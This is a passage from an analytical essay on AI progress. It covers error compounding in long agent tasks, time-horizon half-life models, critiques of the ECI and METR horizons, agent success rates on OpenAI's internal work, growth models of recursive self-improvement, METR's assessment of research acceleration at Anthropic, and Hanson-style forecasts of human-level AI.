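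The researchers first tested models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, even though the later turns required no new knowledge. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

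Accuracy therefore fell as the task went on, which breaks the formula's assumption that each step is equally likely to succeed. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even when all of those answers were correct, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, so the length of the conversation lowered accuracy by itself. Inserting wrong answers lowered it further, and inserting more of them lowered it more, an effect they call self-conditioning. They attribute this to language models learning to produce likely continuations, since the likely continuation of a series of mistakes is another mistake. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled the length well but still did worse when the conversation included their own errors.

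The reasoning versions of Qwen3 didn't have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that these models worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Ordinary models also did better when the researchers removed the earlier turns, which supports the second explanation.

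In a final test, a model received many words at once and had to return the correct sum at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than six words without written reasoning. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the steps were independent, Claude's result would correspond to 99.95% accuracy per step and GPT-5's to 99.99%, so a test of single steps would hardly distinguish the two models.

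A spreadsheet can add numbers perfectly, so these results are about reliability more than general reasoning. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary for long real-world tasks but not sufficient. Their score also counts a single mistake as failure even if the model corrects it, although a corrected mistake does little harm in most work. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps have an uncorrected mistake, and it can complete about 693 steps half the time without any gain in its accuracy per step. A revised version of METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that in a sample of failed attempts, models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating what hadn't worked.

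### A half-life for AI agents

Most real tasks don't divide into steps that anyone can count. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length in the minutes a person would need and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those minutes. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

0.5^(*t*/*T*₅₀)

where *T*₅₀ is its 50% time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive element. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. On METR's original data, Ord's curve fitted about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two.

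The model makes high reliability look distant. The last column assumes that time horizons double every seven months.

| Success rate required | Longest task, as a share of the 50% horizon | Delay before the agent can do a task of the same length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1/3 | about 1 year |
| 90% | 1/7 | about 2 years |
| 99% | 1/70 | about 4 years |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | about 6 years |

Each further nine takes about two years, much as in Karpathy's march of nines.

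Some of METR's data didn't fit a constant failure rate. The revised paper reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but a constant rate implies they would be about three times shorter. People's success also fell more slowly with task length than it would at a constant rate. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts they would complete 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. (Ord's paper gives a prediction of 6.25%, but it halves the chance of success each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring it.) Ord thought people might be better at recovering from earlier mistakes.

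Hamilton (January 2026) asked whether an agent's failure rate stays constant or falls during a long task. His curve raises *t*/*T*₅₀ to a power *κ*. The rate is constant if *κ* is 1 and appears to fall as the task goes on if *κ* is less than 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton's estimates of *κ* were about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. Ord then abandoned the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

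Estimates of high reliability depend heavily on the choice of curve. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 99% horizon is about 10 minutes with a constant rate, but less than 40 seconds with *κ* at 0.6.

Zhao objects that a curve fitted across many tasks can't show what happens within a task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. On one-hour tasks, it completes 84% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. A single constant failure rate fitted to that result would predict 4% on four-hour tasks, but the agent completes 25% because it still solves half of the easy ones. Its failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task.

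Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations. If the risk is constant, a model is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at an equally hard two-hour task. If the risk rises during a task, the model is more likely to succeed at both short attempts, because neither reaches the riskier second hour. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling risk for any model. In the older of METR's two data sets, the risk appeared to rise for all five leading models.

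The evidence for a rising risk is weaker in the newer data set. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The method also assumes that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, which we can't confirm from the data. We therefore don't know whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work. A forecaster can still use the fitted curve to predict how often an agent will complete tasks from the same mix.

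### Points and hours are not equal steps

Percentage scores flatten near the top because a test has a fixed number of questions, and some of the questions models still miss may have wrong official answers, as many ImageNet photographs do. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that scores can usually rank models correctly but don't show how far apart they are. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better.

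The ECI partly corrects for the flattening by assuming that scores follow an S-shaped curve. On any one benchmark, it treats the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88%, and from 88% to 95% as equal, so a 7-point gain near the top counts as much as a 23-point gain in the middle. But these steps are equal only because of the assumed curve. Lewis points out that other S-shaped curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. He compares the ECI to IQ, whose designers fix the scale so that people's scores form a bell curve. This makes the gap between 85 and 100 equal to the gap between 130 and 145 by definition, not by measurement.

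A different curve would mostly change small gaps between models. A more basic problem is that the ECI's points measure success on benchmarks, and nobody knows how that translates into ability. If the ECI rises by 14 points a year, ability could be growing at a steady, increasing or decreasing rate.

Lewis argues that hours aren't equal steps of ability either, though they look more solid because METR measures them in human working time. In the figures he uses, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. He also found that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 more percentage points on METR's set of tasks. On charts of the same results, those scores rise in fairly straight lines, while hours curve steeply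 upward.

Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A doctoral exam question in mathematics might take him weeks with a textbook and a doctoral student a small fraction of that, but he doubts that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If he is right, each doubling of the horizon might be an equal step in ability, and exponential growth in the horizon would mean steady progress.

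I think hours are still a useful unit for an employer, who pays for time, but they can't show that machine intelligence itself is growing exponentially.

### Tests that suit the models

The choice of tests can also make progress appear to change pace. Most of the many benchmarks released around 2024 covered mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the same areas in which developers were training reasoning models. When an index adds such tests, gains in these areas count as gains in general ability. In the ECI's data, Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, as he would expect if the index had shifted toward what the newer models do well.

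He thinks METR's measure may have a similar problem. About a quarter of its tasks are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. Progress sped up around when models had mastered the short actions and started to solve the projects. If a project is a chain of short actions, a small gain in accuracy per action produces a large gain in completed projects, as in the column for 100-step tasks above. Steady improvement would then appear to speed up once models reached the projects.

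Fitting one curve to both kinds of task also means that more successes can lower a model's measured horizon. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

If Lewis is right, the 2024 speed-up in both the ECI and the time horizon is much weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems. WeirdML V2, which doesn't separate models so sharply, showed no speed-up. Lewis admits that his case is far from conclusive, and new tests can't explain all the gains. Scores on MATH, which dates from 2021, also rose steeply, and DeepSeek's R1 did much better than the model it was built from. But these gains came largely on the kinds of test that suit reasoning models, so they are good evidence that the new training worked but weaker evidence of how much general ability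 improved.

### What agents complete at work

Real work is a useful check because nobody designed it to distinguish between models. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and that the goal may change along the way.

OpenAI's November 2026 figures are among the most detailed on how often agents complete such work alone. Success rates on two-to-eight-hour tasks at least doubled between March and October, but they vary even more between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

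| Kind of work | Completed without human help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that serve models | 25% |

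The broad categories cover August to October and may overlap with the others. Task length may explain part of the spread, since answering a question usually takes less time than building an environment.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, which could distort the trend in either direction. If requests are split evenly between monitoring and serving code, the agents succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring grows to three quarters of the requests, the rate rises to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. But if researchers give better agents harder work, the overall rate will understate the agents' progress.

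### Naam's case against the horizon charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam bases his case against the charts on how far they exceed the OpenAI and Google data. He estimates the benchmark values with a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five ECI points, which gives nearly nine hours for OpenAI. The company's own data give 16 minutes, even after he adjusted the figure upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, overestimated the real figure more than a hundredfold.

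Naam doesn't accuse the forecasters of dishonesty, since they had little data from real work. He acknowledges that METR and *AI 2027* had already expected a gap between benchmark times and real ones.

A constant gap would delay the forecasts without changing their direction. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the delay would be about 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. His evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the trend in the charts. The rough fit to OpenAI's success rates supports this claim for the 80% horizon but not for the 50% horizon, which grew at close to the benchmark pace.

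The 80% horizon matters because an employer who wants to stop checking an agent's work will usually need at least that much reliability. But it is very sensitive to requests that no agent could complete. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible, whatever their length, and Ord's constant failure rate applies to the rest. The agent must then complete 94% of the possible requests to reach 80% overall. The impossible ones cut its 50% horizon by 23% and its 80% horizon by 73%. The 16-minute figure therefore depends heavily on Naam's adjustment for impossible requests.

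Testing agents on a wider mix of work has a similar effect. If researchers started giving agents both easier and harder tasks of the same length, the success curve would flatten, and the 80% horizon could stall even while agents improved at every kind of task. Zhao cites Jonas Moss's analysis of METR's data, in which allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

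OpenAI could test Naam's claim by saving several hundred real requests from a single month, along with the files and tools the agents had at the time, and giving each new model the same requests. If the 80% horizon still barely moved, changes in what researchers delegate could not explain it.

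## Whether AI research now speeds itself up

The requests in OpenAI's figures come from its own researchers, so an agent that completes one helps build its successor. Kurzweil, Good and Yudkowsky all expected such help to accelerate progress. Whether it does depends on how much research the agents add and how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

### The growth model

Economists usually start from a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

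d*A*/d*t* = *E*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology and *E* is research effort. For AI, *A* usually means algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of the same ability. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the number of improvements a year. If λ is lower, doubling effort produces fewer than twice as many, because some of the added researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, constant effort raises *A* by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, constant effort adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of *A*.

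Dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate of *E*^λ/*A*^β. If effort is flat and β is above 0, growth slows as technology improves. Growth stays steady only if effort grows β/λ times as fast as technology.

If AI systems do all the research, so that effort rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Each doubling of technology takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows both cases for β = 1 and a first doubling of one year.

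| Doubling | Time taken if λ = 1.2 | Time taken if λ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| 3rd | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| 5th | 6.9 months | 20.9 months |
| 10th | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |

With λ at 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 years, so the formula predicts infinite technology by then. In reality, chips, electricity or the best possible algorithm would set a limit first. With λ at 0.8, progress never stops, but each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

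Economists rarely assume a λ above 1, but whether growth speeds up depends only on the ratio λ/β, called the return to research. The return is roughly the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of effort. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when the return is above 1, so a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.5 would also produce acceleration, though a slower one.

### Harder ideas and high returns

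The best-known evidence that research productivity is falling comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found declines in fields from farming to computer chips. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

This is weaker evidence against a feedback loop than it seems, because the return on research was high. Over the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so the return was about 5. If chips had been able to do all the work of designing better chips, progress would have accelerated greatly. They couldn't, so companies had to hire more people to keep the pace steady.

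In AI and other software, ideas also get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites two sets of estimates, one by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho in 2024 and the other by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in 2025. Both imply that progress would slow if research effort stayed flat, but the returns are much closer to 1 than they were for chips. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated a return of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, published a central estimate of about 1.2 for AI software in 2025, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

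The range is wide because nobody outside the companies can measure either part of the calculation well. When growth is steady, the return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold. If total effort triples every year, published estimates of efficiency growth give these returns:

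| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First training stage, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| First training stage, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| First training stage, another method | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages, newer estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

On the first two estimates progress would slow even if AI did all the research, and on the last two it would accelerate.

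### A loop below the threshold

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three links. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. Multiplying the three gives the strength of the loop. If it is above 1, progress speeds up even with a fixed number of people and a fixed amount of training compute, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

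Even full automation of research doesn't guarantee this. As with Good's self-improving machines, each gain may be smaller than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop sustains itself if each additional point of AI capability on the ECI raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a 9% increase per point compounds to make research about 3.3 times as productive after a year, while a 15% increase makes it about 7 times as productive.

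They conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining in September 2026, though it was getting stronger and might soon become self-sustaining. Naam also argued that month that the loop was too weak to cause an explosion. The 9% figure is a rough calculation and could well be too high, since engineers who enjoy a new tool may overestimate its effect on the whole company.

The calculation leaves out a slower loop, in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic's share of the total grows, even if neither company's growth speeds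 up.

### Doing more tasks and doing them cheaply

The growth model treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

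Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, instead divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on them with a given amount of computing power. He shows that an explosion with fixed staff and chips requires both to improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the work almost for free, but everyone has to wait for the people who do the rest. With unlimited AI labour, total research can rise to at most

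(1 − *α*)^(−1/(1−*σ*))

times what the people could do alone. Here *α* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *σ* measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's value for *σ*, 0.61, the limit is about 6 times if AI can do half of the tasks and about 370 times if it can do 90%. If no such substitution were possible, the limits would be only 2 and 10.

If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of tasks but has no more computing power to do them. A company whose chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers gains only that much labor, even if its AI can do every task.

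The two conditions are

*r*_E = *λη*/*β* > 1 and *r*_C = *λμ*/((1 − *σ*)*β*) > 1

where *η* is the percentage by which efficiency rises when technology improves by 1%, and *μ* is the percentage by which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Tadepalli took the growth of efficiency from published estimates. For capability, he combined METR's time horizons with data on how long tasks take people.

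| Return | Central estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Both returns were above 1 in 49% of his simulations. Time horizons are an uncertain measure of ability, but this matters less here because half the central capability return would still be 1.7, well above 1. The 49% largely reflects how little outsiders know about efficiency, which was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

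Even the central estimate implies only a mild acceleration at first. With a return of 1.07, doubling all the research done so far would raise the pace by about 5%.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All these estimates rely on public data, which leave out most of what happens inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, used internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of staff numbers, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, merged code and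 spending on AI agents.

METR compared growth before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have since grown 1.9 times as fast, or about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. The estimate depends on models the public hasn't seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October. Anthropic had calculated 1.7 without the newest ones.

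METR gives three ranges, which press accounts don't always distinguish:

| Range | What it describes |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | The 95% confidence interval for the growth of the index |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Results from different ways of analysing the scores |
| 1.3 to 3 times | METR's judgement of Anthropic's overall pace on well-specified tasks |

Most of the METR staff on the project thought the pace had roughly doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to a factor of 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz presents the range from 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval, which it is not.

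The estimate also depends on which companies' models METR includes. Bot Mutiny reports that it falls to 1.4 with models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also warns that the index consists mainly of verifiable tasks, so progress on other tasks may have sped up less. However, some growth rates inside Anthropic had risen further in recent months.

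Even a doubling surprised many people who follow the subject. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has written a lot about automated AI research, had expected AI to progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

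The staff's estimates are much higher. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company.

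The two figures can both be right. If AI does half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the other half, the whole job takes 54% as long as before, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Time spent waiting for experiments or decisions reduces the gain further.

Merged code is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that on every standard economic model he tried, this increase implies that coding agents alone have at least doubled researchers' output. The argument holds only if a line of code is as useful and as concise as it used to be, which is doubtful if agents write longer programs than people do. Kwa presents this as his own view and says that others at METR disagree.

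AI seems to contribute to AI research mostly as an assistant. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions were still a small share of progress, though there were signs that this share would soon grow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at judging which goals to pursue.

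### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says revealing what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and could show others how to go faster.

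This is a reasonable motive, but it means outsiders must rely almost entirely on METR's word for its conclusions about causes. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team disagreed about them. The 80% figure is therefore much less certain than the finding that benchmark scores have risen faster.

Anthropic's public statements about its research speed were more cautious than its private ones, even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public during the assessment and so had an interest in appearing to progress quickly. In August it told the public that AI had made its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators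 in it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though METR agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

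METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months, including shortages of data, computing power for training or experiments, and further algorithmic improvements. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that nothing clearly prevents further acceleration. METR was more careful. Its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, and it said it wasn't confident in its latest one. Because Anthropic redacted most of this analysis, other researchers can't easily judge who is right.

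### What a doubled pace implies

A company that progresses twice as fast as before isn't necessarily in a self-sustaining acceleration. The growth model allows at least three outcomes after AI starts to help with research:

| AI's help | Pace of algorithmic progress compared with no help |
| --- | --- |
| Doubles research effort once, then stays the same | 2 times at first, 1.2 times after one year, 1.06 times after two |
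| Grows with capability, loop strength 0.6 | Rises gradually to at least 2.5 times, then stays steady |
| Grows with capability, loop strength above 1 | Keeps rising until something else limits it |

The first row assumes that λ is 1 and that staff and computing power together triple every year. The extra pace disappears quickly because faster progress uses up the easier ideas faster. A full year at nearly double the old pace therefore suggests that AI's contribution grew during the year.

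The second row uses a loop strength of 0.6, which is the 9% divided by the 15% implied by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. The 2.5 comes from 1/(1 − 0.6), the same calculation as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. It is a minimum because larger training runs also make the AI researchers better. This loop is too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself, but it can more than double the pace while companies keep adding people and chips.

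METR's doubling is therefore compatible with either a weak or a strong loop. It is also compatible with the steady line that public ECI records have followed since 2024, because much of the evidence for the doubling comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic had used. The evidence would show a self-sustaining loop only if the pace kept rising well beyond two or three times the old one without faster growth in staff or computing power.

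### Sooner automation and an explosion

Davidson makes a similar distinction in his response to METR's report. He takes the report as strong evidence that AI will automate all AI research sooner than he had expected, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. But he considers it only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power.

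He bases this on what METR's findings imply about each link in the loop. The link from more capable models to more research labour now looks much stronger to him, because a moderate rise in the ECI greatly increased useful labour. The link from labour to total research effort looks only a little stronger, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. The link from effort to better models also looks slightly stronger because of gains from reinforcement learning.

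These updates depend on one another. If researchers achieved the speed-up without much help from AI, as a sceptic may believe, each unit of their effort must have produced more than expected, which would make the loop stronger once AI did supply the effort. Anyone who accepts that the pace doubled therefore has to raise their estimate of at least one link.

Davidson is still unsure whether AI progress will accelerate in a self-sustaining way. Even if it doesn't, he expects progress to become two to three times as fast once AI does all the research.

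### Experiments need computing power

An AI system can quickly suggest many changes to a training method, but finding out which ones work still requires training models. OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of models it released, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rest went to experiments and training runs that did not directly produce a released model.

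How much this limits the feedback loop depends on whether better researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments. The table shows total research effort when labour increases but computing power for experiments doesn't. The second column assumes that effort increases only if labour and computing power both do. The third column calculates effort as 2/(1/*L* + 1/*K*) and the fourth as √(*LK*), where *L* is labour, *K* is computing power, and both start at 1.

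| Labour | No substitution | Hard to substitute | Easier to substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 1.00 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 100 times | 1.00 | 1.98 | 10.00 |

METR's finding counts heavily against the second column, as Davidson points out, because progress sped up while the growth of computing power did not. But the finding is little help in choosing between the other two columns, which give similar results while AI adds only a little labour. They differ fivefold once AI multiplies labour by 100. In the third column, effort can never more than double, so an acceleration of the size that METR found would already be near that limit.

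Historical data haven't settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, both among their co-authors, which tried to infer the answer from how companies responded when the prices of labour and computing power changed, but its results were inconclusive. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power used for experiments and training, so his 49% would probably be lower if a shortage of computing power for either could stop the loop.

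### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. For example, the shortcuts in ResNet left the error of an 18-layer network almost unchanged but cut the top-1 error of a 34-layer network from 28.5% to 25.0%. A research team that could train only 18-layer networks would have seen little reason to adopt the shortcuts.

Gundlach and colleagues' estimates suggest that much of the progress in language models depends on scale, with yearly efficiency gains of about 2.5-fold for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If so, AI researchers working with a fixed amount of training compute might make much less progress than past trends suggest, no matter how many researchers there were. Davidson thinks this could still prevent an intelligence explosion, though he counts METR's failure to find a bottleneck as evidence against it.

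This limit would matter less while companies keep building larger data centres, since researchers would keep gaining access to new scales. If spending stopped growing, the limit would matter much more, and progress would then have to come from a self-sustaining loop.

### A narrow acceleration

AI will probably speed up some parts of AI research more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making a model's software run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of network. This could produce a burst of progress that soon ends. If training consists of two steps that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Even if that step became free, the total would still be $50 million. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. Software that uses half of a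 chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

The loop could also sustain itself without producing equally fast progress in general reasoning. It needs only the skills that improve algorithms, many of which produce results that can be checked. Models might become much better at programming and running experiments while improving slowly at tasks such as judging a business plan.

The two kinds of skill overlap, however, because research also requires judgement. As long as people have to choose the goals, as they do at Anthropic, their judgement limits how far AI can speed up research. Models that could choose research goals well would remove that limit, and they might also be better at other decisions whose results no program can check.

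## What the dispute does to forecasts of human-level AI

A forecast of when AI will reach human level combines a target, an estimate of how far away it is, and an assumption about whether progress toward it will speed up or slow down. Changing only the assumption about pace can shorten the forecast from several centuries to a few decades.

### Hanson's two to four centuries

Robin Hanson worked in AI research before he became an economist. In 2012, the year the Toronto network won the ImageNet contest, he estimated in *AI Progress Estimate* that the areas of AI he knew best, those that use probability, had come 5–10% of the way to human-level abilities in the previous twenty years. He saw no noticeable acceleration over that period. Over thirty years he saw a slowdown, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had been such a big advance.

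Hanson then asked other experienced researchers the same questions about their own subfields. According to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), they generally answered less than 10%, and only one, in the slowest-moving subfield, had seen progress speed up. At a steady pace, a subfield that covers 5% of the distance in 20 years would take 400 years to cover all of it, and one that covers 10% would take 200. Hanson later wrote, on this basis, that half of AI's subfields would take two to four centuries to reach a human level, and that a broadly capable AI would probably take longer.

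AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* explains that such an extrapolation assumes that progress continues at the average rate people have seen so far, and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches a human level. The forecast depends heavily on the assumption of a constant rate. The table shows how long a subfield that has covered 5% of the distance in 20 years would need for the other 95%.

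| Pace from now on | Time needed |
| --- | --- |
| Stays constant | 380 years |
| Doubles every 10 years | 48 years |
| Doubles every 7 years | 37 years |
| Doubles every 5 years | 29 years |

This may explain a puzzle that Grace (2015) described in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* Researchers who were asked directly expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, although most subfields had apparently covered only 5–10% of the remaining distance in the previous twenty. Both answers can be right if the pace of progress doubles about every seven years, but Hanson's respondents had seen almost no sign of such acceleration. Grace also suggested that Hanson's small sample might have included too many slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress.

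Hanson's sample is a weakness. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, criticises how most early surveys found their respondents, and describes Hanson's respondents as people he "happened to ask". When AI Impacts put similar questions to a much larger group in 2016, more of them reported acceleration. The same method produced a forecast of 36 years from their answers and 372 years from Hanson's survey.

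At a constant pace, Hanson's subfields would have covered only about 9–17% of the distance by 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the progress since 2012 in image recognition, speech, translation and mathematics. Nobody can say exactly how far each subfield has come, because a model can pass a test without matching people across the whole subfield, as with the models that can't follow a tangled line. But Hanson's respondents were judging subfields that mostly had their own methods, and they had no reason to expect one method, training large neural networks, to advance so many of them at once.

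### From a doubling time to a date

Time horizons make the role of returns easier to see. Suppose that the best model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February 2026, and that the target is 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. The horizon has to double log₂(2,000/12) times, which is about 7.4. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *q* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

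*d*(*q*^*n* − 1)/(*q* − 1) months,

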